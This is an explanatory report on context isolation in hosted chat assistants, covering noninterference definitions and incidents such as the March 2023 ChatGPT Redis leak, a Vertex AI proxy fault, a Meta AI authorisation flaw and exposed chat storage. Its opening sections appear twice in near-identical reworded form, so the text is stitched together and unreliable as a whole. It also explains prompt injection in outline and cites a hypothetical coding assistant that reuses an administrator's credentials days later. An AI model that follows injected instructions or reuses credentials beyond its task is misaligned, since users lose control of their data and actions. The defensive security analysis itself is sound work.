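# How hosted chat assistants keep conversations apart, how that fails, and how vendors disclose the failures

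## What isolation between conversations is meant to guarantee

A hosted chat assistant is a program that answers people's messages from computers its vendor runs. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Millions of people share the same pools of machines, but each person sees what looks like a private exchange. Context isolation is the guarantee that one conversation will not reveal or affect another unless the user or the product's stated design allows it.

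Here, "context" means the text a model receives when it writes a reply: the vendor's system instructions (standing directions that users normally do not see), earlier messages, files, search results and stored memories. A reply can draw only on this text and on what the model retains from training. Isolation therefore depends mostly on the ordinary software that gathers the text and controls whose data may go into it.

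### The path of a message

Take a user who has spent an evening planning a trip with an assistant and now types "what would that cost for two?"

The browser sends the question with a session token, a string it received when the user logged in. The vendor's server looks up the token, finds the account and attaches the account's identifier to the request. Every later step relies on that identifier. The account holder is a tenant, the shared-computing term for a customer, whether a person or an organisation, whose data the service must keep separate from other customers' data.

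The server then fetches the earlier messages of this conversation from a database, since "that" means nothing without them. Other software adds anything else that may help. In ChatGPT, this can include past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Much of this comes from memory, a product feature that stores facts from past conversations, or searches those conversations, and adds the result to later contexts. ChatGPT looks for past material when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history for every reply.

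The finished context goes to a model server, a machine that runs the model for many users at once. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this step as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the model and aₜ is its next action, either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. The model works from p, the user's prompt; Trₜ₋₁, the record of actions and results so far; and Mₜ, the stored memory and the system instructions. The formula includes no other inputs. The tilde means that the model samples its output, so the same input can produce different replies. The model keeps no record of its own between requests, so the software has to supply the conversation again for each further question. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses the engineering term for this when it describes Claude without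 the memory feature as "a stateless chat interface".

The server may, however, keep some of the model's intermediate results between requests. When a model processes text, it computes keys and values for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The server can store these in a KV cache and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text, which saves computation without adding information to the context.

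If the answer requires current fares, the model cannot fetch them itself. It writes a structured request, and the surrounding software decides whether to carry it out. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The host application sends the conversation to the model, reads the tool requests in its output and passes them on, so the model never connects directly to a data source. If the task requires running code, the software runs it in a container, which is closed off from other users' programs. The software then adds the results to the context and runs the model again.

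Finally, the service sends the reply over the connection the question came from, saves it in the conversation's history, and may write a new memory.

The software around the model therefore has to keep conversations apart, and a better-behaved model would not help much. If the history lookup returns another user's messages, the model will treat them as part of the current conversation, because the text may not show that they came from someone else.

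### Three boundaries and the promises about them

When a user complains that an assistant "mixed up" conversations, the assistant may have shown them another person's data, carried something over from one of their own earlier chats, or let a web page or app steer what it did within a single chat. Vendors make different promises about each of these problems.

A cross-user leak exposes one user's data to another, which no product feature justifies unless somebody chose to share the data. Google promises customers of Workspace, its office suite for organisations, that Gemini does not "share your prompt or the generated response with other users or organizations". In the same privacy material, Google also states that "Your content is not used for any other customers."

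Vendors also make promises about what sharing exposes. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a shared project, which is a folder of related chats, files and instructions that several people can use, cannot access a member's memories or custom instructions from outside it. Someone who receives a link to one chat from a private project can see that chat but not the project's other chats. Within an organisation's account, isolation is deliberately looser. Anthropic states that the owners of a Claude team or enterprise account cannot view a member's individual memories in their settings but can obtain members' incognito chats through data exports.

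Memory is meant to carry some information **between one user's own conversations**, so the vendors' promises concern the places where a user can stop the transfer. Projects are one such place, though they differ from vendor to vendor more than the shared name suggests.

A ChatGPT project can have "project-only" memory, which lets its chats refer to each other but not to anything outside the project, and prevents outside chats from referring to them. Under the default setting, isolation depends on the plan. On Enterprise and Edu plans, project chats and outside chats cannot refer to each other, but project chats still use the account's saved memories, which can include facts saved outside the project. On all other plans, including Business, project chats and outside chats can refer to each other.

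In a Claude project, search of past chats stays within the project, but by default memory does not. A project chat also uses memory from chats outside projects, and what it adds to the project's memory can appear in those outside chats. A user who wants full separation has to turn off the "Use account memory" setting. Anthropic still describes the older design, in which every project had its own separate memory, for the small number of organisations that have not moved to the new one.

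Google's counterpart is the notebook. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini considers every chat in a notebook when it responds, unless the user disables "notebook memory". Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* describes notebooks as a "dedicated, focused space" but does not guarantee that the account's other chats are kept out of a notebook or that a notebook's chats are kept out of the rest of the account.

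OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* describe each company's version of temporary chats, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives the retention period for Gemini.

| | ChatGPT temporary chat | Claude incognito chat | Gemini temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing memories | Yes, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message | No, though profile preferences and custom styles still apply | No personalised responses |
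| Additions to memory | None while the chat stays temporary; the user can later save it as a regular chat | None; the user cannot convert it | None |
| Vendor's own copy | Up to 30 days | 30 days, or longer if an organisation's settings require it | 72 hours |

"Temporary" thus means that the chat is kept separate from other chats, not that the vendor deletes its text at once. Regardless of personalisation settings, OpenAI allows its safety features to use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

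The ChatGPT column reflects a recent change. OpenAI had promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats "won't use memory". In late August 2026 it added a choice between personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats. Notebookcheck found the choice on a free account in Germany on 29 August, although the release notes had named only paid plans. A temporary chat that mentioned the user's stored dietary preferences would therefore have broken OpenAI's promise at the start of that summer, but by September this was an intended feature. Anyone who judges a report of cross-conversation influence (an effect of one conversation on another in the same account) needs to know which promise applied to the user's plan and settings on that day.

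Isolation is meant to separate sources inside a single context, which can hold text from the vendor, the user, a web page, an email and several apps. The danger is prompt injection, in which content the model reads contains hidden instructions and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) explains that ChatGPT labels each message with a role, which gives the model some help in telling these sources apart. System messages from the platform have the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools. Training makes the model tend to follow this order, but the software doesn't enforce it. The paper describes the context as a "persistent, flat, untagged data store" that the user and all connected apps share, and contrasts it with older systems that ran outside programs. Multics separated its users' memory in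 the 1960s, Android runs each app under its own user identity, and iOS confines each app to a sandbox. ChatGPT's context has no comparable separation, though its app directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May 2026.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the lack of isolation between apps is an architectural flaw that no small patch will repair. They accept that the design exists for convenience. A user who asks for a flight and then says "add the departure to my calendar" wants one app's output to reach another, and the shared context makes that easy. I don't think this convenience answers their criticism, because Android apps also exchange data, but through channels the system controls.

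## What isolation between conversations is meant to guarantee

Hosted chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer people's messages from computers their vendors run. Millions of people share the same pools of machines, but each sees what looks like a private exchange. Context isolation is the guarantee that one conversation will not reveal or affect another, except where the user or the product's stated design allows it.

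In this report, "context" means the text a model receives when it writes a reply: the vendor's system instructions (standing directions that users normally do not see), earlier messages, files, search results and stored memories. A reply can draw only on this text and on what the model retains from training. Isolation therefore depends mostly on the ordinary software that gathers the text and controls whose data may go into it.

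### The path of a message

Take a user who has spent an evening planning a trip with an assistant and now types "what would that cost for two?"

The browser sends the question together with a session token, a string it received when the user logged in. The vendor's server uses the token to find the account and attaches the account's identifier to the request. Every later step relies on that identifier. In shared computing, the account holder is called a tenant, meaning a person or organisation whose data the service must keep separate from other customers' data.

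The server then fetches the earlier messages of this conversation from a database, because the word "that" is unclear without them. Other software adds any other material that may help. In ChatGPT, this can include past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Much of this comes from memory, a product feature that stores facts from past conversations, or searches those conversations, and adds the result to later contexts. ChatGPT searches the history only when past material seems likely to improve the answer.

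The finished context goes to a model server, a machine that runs the model for many users at once. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this step as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the model and aₜ is its next action, either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Its only inputs are p, the user's prompt; Trₜ₋₁, the record of actions and results so far; and Mₜ, the stored memory, which in this notation also includes the system instructions. The tilde means that the model samples its output, so the same input can produce different replies. The model keeps no record of its own between requests, so the software has to supply the conversation again when the user asks a further question. Engineers call such a system stateless, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude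 without the memory feature as "a stateless chat interface".

The server may, however, keep the intermediate results (keys and values) that the model computes for each token, which is a word or part of one. It can store them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them when the next request begins with the same text. The cache saves computation and adds no information to the context.

If the answer requires current fares, the model cannot fetch them itself, so it writes a structured request that the surrounding software can carry out or refuse. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under the protocol, the host application sends the conversation to the model, picks the tool requests out of its output and passes them on, so the model never connects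 directly to a data source. If a task requires running code, the software runs it in a container, an environment closed off from other users' programs. The software then adds the results to the context and runs the model again.

Finally the service sends the reply back to the device that asked, saves it in the conversation's history, and perhaps writes a new memory.

The software around the model therefore has to keep conversations apart, and improving the model's behavior would not help much. If the history lookup returns a stranger's messages, the model will treat them as part of the current conversation, because the text may contain nothing that shows they came from another one.

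### Three boundaries and the promises about them

A user who complains that an assistant "mixed up" conversations may be describing quite different problems. The assistant may have shown another person's data or carried something over from the user's own earlier chat, or a web page or app may have steered the assistant's actions within a single chat.

A cross-user leak exposes one user's data to another, and no product feature justifies it unless somebody chose to share the data. In its privacy hub, Google promises customers of Workspace, its office suite for organisations, that Gemini does not "share your prompt or the generated response with other users or organizations". Google adds in another version of the hub, "Your content is not used for any other customers."

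Vendors also promise to limit what sharing exposes. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes projects as folders of related chats, files and instructions that several people can use together. A shared project has no access to a member's memories or custom instructions from outside it. Someone who receives a link to one chat from a private project can see only that chat. Separation between members of an organisation's account is deliberately looser. Anthropic states that the owners of a Claude team or enterprise account cannot view a member's individual memories but can obtain members' incognito chats through data exports.

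Memory is meant to carry some information between a user's own conversations, so promises of isolation apply where the user can stop that flow. Projects are one such place, but the isolation they provide varies. In ChatGPT, chats in a project with "project-only" memory can refer to each other but not to anything outside the project, and outside chats cannot refer to them. Under the default setting, isolation depends on the plan. On Enterprise and Edu plans, project chats and outside chats cannot refer to each other, but project chats still use the account's saved memories, so a fact the user saved elsewhere can still turn up. On the remaining plans, including Business, project chats and outside chats can refer to each other.

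In a Claude project, search of past chats stays within the project, but memory by default does not. A project chat also uses memory from chats outside projects, and what it adds to the project's memory can appear in those outside chats. Users who want full separation have to turn off the "Use account memory" setting. Anthropic still documents the older design, in which every project had its own separate memory, for the few organisations that have not moved to the new one.

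Google's counterpart is the notebook. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini uses every chat in a notebook as context when it responds, unless the user disables "notebook memory". Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* describes a "dedicated, focused space" but does not promise separation from the account's other chats.

Temporary chats are the other way to stop information from passing between conversations. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* set out each product's rules, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives the retention period for Gemini.

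| | ChatGPT temporary chat | Claude incognito chat | Gemini temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing memories | Yes, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message | No, though profile preferences and custom styles still apply | No personalised responses |
| Additions to memory | None while the chat stays temporary; the user can later save it as a regular chat | None; the user cannot convert it | None |
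| Vendor's own copy | Up to 30 days | 30 days, or longer under an organisation's settings | 72 hours |

A "temporary" chat is thus kept separate from other chats, but the vendor does not necessarily delete its text at once. In rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI's safety features may also use limited information from earlier conversations, regardless of the user's personalisation settings.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* promised that temporary chats "won't use memory", but in late August 2026 OpenAI began letting users choose between personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats. The release notes named only paid plans, though Notebookcheck found the choice on a free account in Germany on 29 August. A temporary chat that mentioned the user's stored dietary preferences would have broken the older promise, but the new rule allows this in a personalised chat. Anyone judging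 a report of cross-conversation influence (an effect of one conversation on another in the same account) therefore needs to know which promise applied to the user's plan and settings on that day.

A single context can contain text from the vendor, the user, a web page, an email and several apps. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

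To help the model tell sources apart, ChatGPT attaches a role to each message, as Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) explain in *Confused ChatGPT*. System messages from the platform have the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then tool output. But the model learns this order in training, and a trained tendency is weaker than a barrier in software. Wang and colleagues describe the context as a "persistent, flat, untagged data store" that the user and all connected apps share. They contrast it with older systems that admitted outside programs: Multics separated its users' memory in the 1960s, Android runs each app under its own user identity, and iOS confines each app to a sandbox. ChatGPT's context has no comparable separation, although its app directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May 2026.

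The shared context lets one app's output reach another, as when a user asks for a flight and then wants the departure added to a calendar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this need but conclude that the lack of isolation is an architectural flaw that no small patch will fix. Their comparison with Android supports this conclusion, because Android apps also exchange data, but through channels that the operating system controls.

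Vendors mostly offer warnings and requests for approval at this boundary. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before an app searches outside a project. Gaire and colleagues report that a person's approval is the main defence, and often the only one, for tools that use the Model Context Protocol.

### A formal statement

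For two users, isolation splits into a confidentiality condition and an integrity condition. Let a and b stand for everything that users A and B type, upload or connect. View(a, b) is everything A can observe: replies, files, the list of past chats, and also how long each answer takes. Because the model samples, View is a probability distribution and not one fixed text. Confidentiality requires that for every a, and for any two inputs b and b′ that B might have given,

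View(a, b) = View(a, b′)

If the equation holds, A can watch for as long as he likes and learn nothing about what B wrote. Integrity concerns what A's assistant does on A's behalf, such as calling tools, sending messages or changing files and memories. With Act(a, b) for the distribution of those actions, it requires

Act(a, b) = Act(a, b′)

Computer scientists call conditions like these noninterference. The confidentiality condition protects B and the integrity condition protects A, and either can fail alone. If A's answers arrive faster whenever B has recently sent the same text, A learns something about B even though the answers themselves are unchanged. If B plants an instruction that makes A's assistant store a false memory, A may notice nothing wrong until the memory affects a later conversation.

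No shared service satisfies the first equation exactly, because answers slow down when many people are online, and B adds to that load. A usable version has to allow for the effects of general load and forbid only differences from which A could infer what B wrote. The equations also treat the model as fixed, but OpenAI, for instance, may use chats from personal accounts to improve later models if the user's settings permit it. B's words could therefore eventually affect A's replies, and vendors govern this with separate training controls. Finally, the equations make no exception for sharing that B has agreed to.

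Siu and colleagues handle agreed sharing better. Their definition starts from a set of sources: users, tools, files, databases, the assistant itself. A relation R lists the permitted flows as ordered pairs, so that (s, s′) belongs to R only if s may pass information to s′. The relation connects sources and not sessions as such, though a source can be as narrow as one user's grocery budget. Cross-context information leakage occurs when "data accessed in one context influences actions in a different context" with other privileges, another user or another session, and the flow lacks permission. In symbols, suppose an action sends the information x to a set of destinations D, and let L(x) be the set of sources from which x came. The action leaks if

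there is an s in L(x) and an s′ in D such that (s, s′) is not in R.

Their example is a customer-service assistant. Using the letters above, suppose B asks about her account balance and the assistant later mentions that balance in a reply to A. The information came from B, so L(x) = {B}; the reply goes to A, so D = {A}. R contains (B, B), because B may see her own balance, but not (B, A), so the reply is a leak. The check would have passed if the assistant had given the balance to B instead.

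Suppose B opens a shared project P and invites A. R gains the pairs (B, P) and (P, A). Replies to A may use what B put into P, provided the software treats that text as coming from P, but B's private memories still have no permitted route to A. This matches OpenAI's rule for shared projects. Because the pairs have a direction, they can also describe ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats, which may use memory but not add to it.

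The definition also applies within one account. Siu and colleagues describe a coding assistant that sees an administrator's credentials during debugging and reuses them four days later for an unrelated check in a live system. This flow can be forbidden under R even if one person owns both sessions.

The definition does not provide a way to compute L. Siu and colleagues present L as an ideal function because tracing which inputs shaped a neural network's output remains an open problem. They found few defences that address this kind of isolation, and they note that current benchmarks usually clear an assistant's memory between tasks, so those benchmarks cannot detect leaks across sessions. The definition also covers only information that an action sends. Response time is not part of any message, so a leak through timing would violate the first equation above but not this definition.

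Other parts of the framework cover integrity. Siu and colleagues count an instruction in outside content as prompt injection only if it came from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A recipe that gives an oven temperature meets only the first condition, because following it serves the user's task. An email that makes a summarising assistant send customer data to a stranger meets both.

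### Why vendors share the machinery, and what each part then needs

Giving every user a private machine would prevent most of these problems, but each machine would need an expensive set of chips to hold a full copy of the model, and it would sit idle nearly all day. Sharing machines reduces this idle time. It also lowers the cost of producing each token, because the chips must read the model's parameters from memory each time, and one reading can serve many conversations if the server processes them together as a batch. The server must then track exactly which row of the batch belongs to which request, since each conversation's text is allowed to influence only its own reply.

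Reusing the KV cache saves computation in a similar way. Suppose every conversation opens with the same 5,000 tokens of system instructions, and 10,000 conversations begin within an hour. Without reuse, the servers process fifty million tokens of instructions. The keys and values for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so the server can compute them once for the shared opening and reuse them for every request that begins that way, which is called prefix caching. This should not change the content of a reply, but it changes the speed, and speed can serve as a side channel, a measurable by-product of computation that reveals something about hidden data. A vendor therefore has to decide whose requests may reuse whose cache, which is a separate matter from checking logins.

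Containers need a different kind of separation. Many of them typically run on one computer and share the core of its operating system, which makes them quick to start and inexpensive. Rules about files, memory and network access keep them apart, and each rule has to hold against code that a user or a prompt injection may have supplied.

As on any large website, users also share databases, caches of recent results, and the connections to them. A cache must file each entry under the right account, or a user who logs in correctly will still get the wrong data. Opening a connection takes time, so servers keep a set of them open and reuse them. The server must read the answer to one request off a connection before using that connection for another. A fault at this step showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' chats in March 2023.

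## Replies, histories and files delivered to the wrong user

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. Without any attack on the service, its servers had fetched one user's data correctly and then sent it to another user who had only opened the site.

### A reply left on a connection

According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that Python programs use to access Redis, a database that holds its data in memory for speed. ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis to avoid querying the main database for every request. The library managed a pool of reusable connections to Redis. Each request took a connection from the pool and returned it after reading the answer.

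Such a connection works like a pair of queues, one for questions and one for answers, and answers are matched to questions only by their order. The servers worked on many requests at once and could cancel one that was still waiting for Redis. If a server cancelled a request after sending the question but before receiving the answer, the library returned the connection to the pool with that answer still to come. The timeline below shows this with two imaginary users, A and B, whose requests happen to use the same connection.

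| Step | What happens | Answers waiting on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B opens ChatGPT. The server borrows the connection and asks Redis for B's chat list. | None |
| 2 | B closes the tab and the server cancels her request. The library returns the connection to the pool. | None, but B's list is on its way |
| 3 | Redis answers the question it received. | B's list |
| 4 | A opens ChatGPT. The server borrows the same connection and asks for A's chat list. | B's list, then A's |
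| 5 | The server reads the first answer in the queue and shows A the titles of B's chats. | A's list |

The next request on the connection would then receive A's own list, so one cancellation could affect several users in a row unless something reset it. A's login was valid throughout, and the server had requested the right list.

Most of these mix-ups ended in a server error. The server accepted a leftover answer only when it happened to match the type of data requested, such as when the server had requested one chat list and received another. The mix-ups became more common at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI changed its server and inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests.

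Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have exposed billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window that morning. Some confirmation emails went to the wrong people and showed the type and last four digits of another subscriber's card. Anyone who opened the "Manage my subscription" page in those hours might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date. Full card numbers were never visible.

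OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data actually reached someone else was "extremely low". It thought billing details might also have leaked before 20 March, but had confirmed no such case. The 1.2% is a share of the subscribers active in those hours, and OpenAI did not publish how many there were, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people it represents. A commenter on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* objected to the percentage and asked for real numbers.

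OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and reported the bug fixed, though selfboot.cn (2023) describes a repair that took long discussions and several attempts. Another commenter on flyingpenguin's post claimed that version 4.5.3 of the library still left a connection unsafe after a cancelled command. That claim is unconfirmed, and it does not show that ChatGPT was still leaking, since OpenAI had also added its own check that data from Redis matches the user who asked for it.

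A similar fault occurred in September 2025 in Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service that gives developers access to models from Google and other companies. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some internal proxies, which relay traffic between servers, mishandled requests in which the client waits for a go-ahead before sending the main part of its message. The proxies then sent the reply meant for one request as the reply to the next one on the same connection. The fault affected streamed replies from Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and other third-party models, but not from Gemini. Google discovered the problem on 23 September, fixed it for Claude on 26 September and finished the remaining repairs on 28 September.

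Google described the scale only as "a limited amount of responses" and rated the severity as medium. But a whole reply can reveal more than a chat title, because it may repeat or summarise whatever the user sent. The recipient was also a developer's program, which could have shown the reply to its own users. Both vendors confirmed these faults, whereas the model may have invented the text in the 2026 report about health data in ChatGPT and the June 2026 reports about Claude.

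### A valid login and someone else's record

A server can also deliver exactly the record a user requested when it should have refused. Logging in establishes who the user is (authentication). The server must separately check whether that user may see a particular record (authorisation).

Stored chats and images have identifiers, which the browser sends back when the user opens or edits one. Let u be the account behind the session token and x the record the browser names. The server should return x only if

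owner(x) = u, or the owner has shared x with u.

If a developer leaves this comparison out of even one function, any logged-in user can use that function to get another person's record by supplying that person's identifier.

In *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, Sandeep (2025), founder of the security firm AppSecure, describes a flaw he found in Meta AI, the assistant from the company behind Facebook. Meta AI numbered each set of generated images and stored it with its prompt. When a user edited an image, the server used the number to find the set but did not check who owned it. A user who sent a different number could therefore receive a stranger's prompt and images. Some numbers appeared in shared links, and Sandeep considered the format predictable enough to guess.

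Sandeep reported the flaw on 26 December 2024 and received $10,000. He quotes a reply in which Meta confirmed that an attacker could have reached users' prompts and AI-generated media, and said it had found no evidence of abuse. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) gives 24 January 2025 as the date of the fix, which Meta confirmed. Sandeep's timeline lists that as a temporary fix and dates the full fix to 24 April. The headline also refers broadly to "private conversations", while Meta mentioned only prompts and generated media.

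Longer, random identifiers would have made guessing impractical, but the ownership check would still have been necessary, because anyone who receives a shared link can read the identifier in it.

In some products almost anyone can obtain a valid login. Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to other companies' models, stores the chats with Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the app's makers had configured Firebase so that outsiders could register as "authenticated" users and read the app's storage. The independent researcher who found this, known as Harry, said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He analysed a sample of a million.

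Bondu, which makes AI-enabled stuffed animals, left a web console open to anyone with a Gmail account. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the console held children's names, birth dates and more than 50,000 transcripts of their conversations. Bondu closed the console after security researchers contacted the company, and it found no sign that anyone had misused the data. An AI-generated assessment in the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) still counts the case as an incident that led to harm, on the grounds that the exposure violated the children's privacy.

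### Restoring another client's conversation

A server can also hand over the model's working state to the wrong user. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, using the server program of llama.cpp, open-source software for running models on one's own machine. The server keeps each conversation's state in a numbered slot. If the operator enables a particular option, clients can save that state, including the KV cache, and reload it later.

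The experiment used two clients of one server, each with its own valid key. The first client held a conversation containing a fresh random marker and saved its state, and the second then asked the server to load that state. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated this 50 times with each of four open-weight models, and the server loaded the other client's conversation in all 200 trials. They give a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 100%, though the repetitions add little, because a server that never checks who owns a saved conversation will fail the same way every time.

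They next had the model continue the restored conversation and looked for the marker in its output, including the separate reasoning text that some models produce. It appeared in 126 of the 200 trials, or 63%, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Server restored the other client's state | Model reproduced the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
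| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the failure to the serving interface because the server restores the state before the model generates any text. Restoration also succeeded equally often with every model, so differences between models cannot explain it. The interface checked that the second client had a valid key but not that the saved state belonged to that key. Phi-4's low figure therefore does not indicate better isolation, because the server had already placed the conversation where the wrong client could use it, and a different continuation might have revealed more. The researchers also looked for unprinted secrets among the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but they list that experiment among their negative results.

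Ibrahim and colleagues attacked only servers they controlled, with the state-saving option switched on, so their result does not measure ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any other large vendor's service. They counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers reachable from the internet on 4 July 2026 but did not test them, so the number that share saved states between strangers is unknown. They reported the flaw to the maintainers, but the paper does not mention a fix. The result gives hosted services a reason to treat a saved KV cache as customer data whose owner the software must check, even though nobody can read it as text.

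### Searching documents that belong to several customers

Many assistants answer questions using documents that customers have uploaded. The software splits each document into passages, computes an embedding for each passage (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, retrieves a fixed number of passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds those passages to the context.

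If several customers share the database, the search must cover only the passages that belong to the tenant t who is asking:

Dₜ = { d in D : owner(d) = t }

Without this tenant filter, the software searches the whole collection D. Suppose two companies have uploaded staff handbooks, and an employee of one asks how many weeks of parental leave she can take. If the other company's handbook words the rule more like her question, its passage ranks first and the model answers from it. She may not realise she has seen text from another company's internal document, because the answer reads like any other. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security flaws, includes a category for vector and embedding weaknesses in its list for language-model applications.

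The software has to filter passages by customer during the search. If it first picks the five closest passages and then removes those of other customers, it may have one left, or none, even though the right handbook contains the answer. Telling the model to ignore other customers' documents comes too late, because the text is already in the context. The software can identify the owner of every passage before it enters the context, but after that the tracing problem that Siu and colleagues left open applies.

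A vendor can avoid depending on a filter by giving each tenant a separate database. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for an imaginary company whose human resources, finance and research departments each had their own copy of the model and their own vector database with its own password. The paper reports a 92% success rate in defending against 55 attacks on the infrastructure.

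That figure covers less than the abstract suggests. In 35 of the tests, the researchers tried to get into the databases with guessed or leaked passwords, and two attempts succeeded. That result depends heavily on the passwords someone chose. In the other 20 tests, the researchers examined log entries visible to a tenant, and two of those contained leaked data. The log result is more instructive because it shows how separate models and databases can still leak through a shared logging system.

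Zhang and colleagues call the 55 tests prompt-based in their abstract, but their appendix excludes prompt attacks from those tests. Elsewhere, they write that no prompt extracted another department's data, but they do not give the number of attempts. They tested neither tenant filters on a shared database nor any commercial assistant, so the paper cannot show how often such filters fail.

A further 72 tests concerned "burn-after-use", the automatic deletion of a conversation and its files when a session ends. A server cannot send a conversation or file to the wrong user after deleting it. Deletion failed in 3 of 30 runs in which the app crashed or the operating system interrupted it, and in 4 of 30 runs that tested deletion on the server, where the causes included lost connections, a crashed server program and a locked file. The deletion timer failed in 2 of 10 runs. In total, deletion failed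 in nine of these 70 runs, or about 13%. The paper's average success rate of 76.75% also includes a 50% score for screen capture, which Zhang and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a related problem in llama.cpp. After twelve clients had used one server in turn, text from eleven of them was still in the program's memory. Clearing selected parts of memory reduced the recoverable copies from 110 to 78, but text from eleven clients remained. Reading this text required access to the machine's memory, so the other clients could not have fetched it over the network.

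### Storage open to anyone

The faults described so far occurred when software mishandled a request from a known user. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported a simpler failure at 302.ai, which sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini through its own platform. The company had left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public, so anyone could read the files without an account, an identifier or a connection fault.

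Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the investigation found 17.6 million files in the storage, mostly images, video and audio by volume. They included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, the replies, the model's name and the time. Some of the logs contained home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed themselves. More than 26,000 ZIP archives held conversation summaries and attached files. Some logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

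The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews researchers thought the exposure was probably an accident but could not be certain how the storage had become public. They found no evidence that criminals had copied the data, though this does not show that nobody did.

An ownership check in 302.ai's chat software would have made no difference, because anyone could access the storage directly. The remedy is to make storage private by default and scan continually for exceptions. The exposed copies came from 302.ai, an intermediary, so the case does not show a breach at OpenAI, Anthropic or the other model providers, though someone who found their own conversation with Claude in the files might reasonably blame Anthropic.

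Intermediaries may be a wider problem. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and login credentials. Outsiders later visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Dragos reported evidence of compromised providers and of marketplace companies that read customers' prompts without authorisation. The use of the planted secrets shows that text escaped, but does not by itself show whether the cause was open storage, an intruder or a curious employee.

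### Where the checks belong

Enforcing the ownership rule at the data store is safer than relying on developers to write the comparison into every function that reads a chat or an image. A large service has many such functions, and one omission was enough to cause the Meta AI flaw. With enforcement at the data store, the server passes the database the account it is acting for, and the database returns only that account's rows. If a developer forgets the comparison, the result is empty, which somebody will notice, instead of containing a stranger's chat. The rule must still check who owns the data. Chat & Ask AI's storage only required users to authenticate.

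A check in Redis would not have prevented the March 2023 fault, because Redis returned B's data for B's request and the mistake came afterwards. That is why OpenAI's added check matters. If each cached record includes its owner's identifier, the server can compare it with the account making the current request just before using the data. For a streamed reply like those on Vertex AI, a request number could serve the same purpose if every proxy along the way preserves it.

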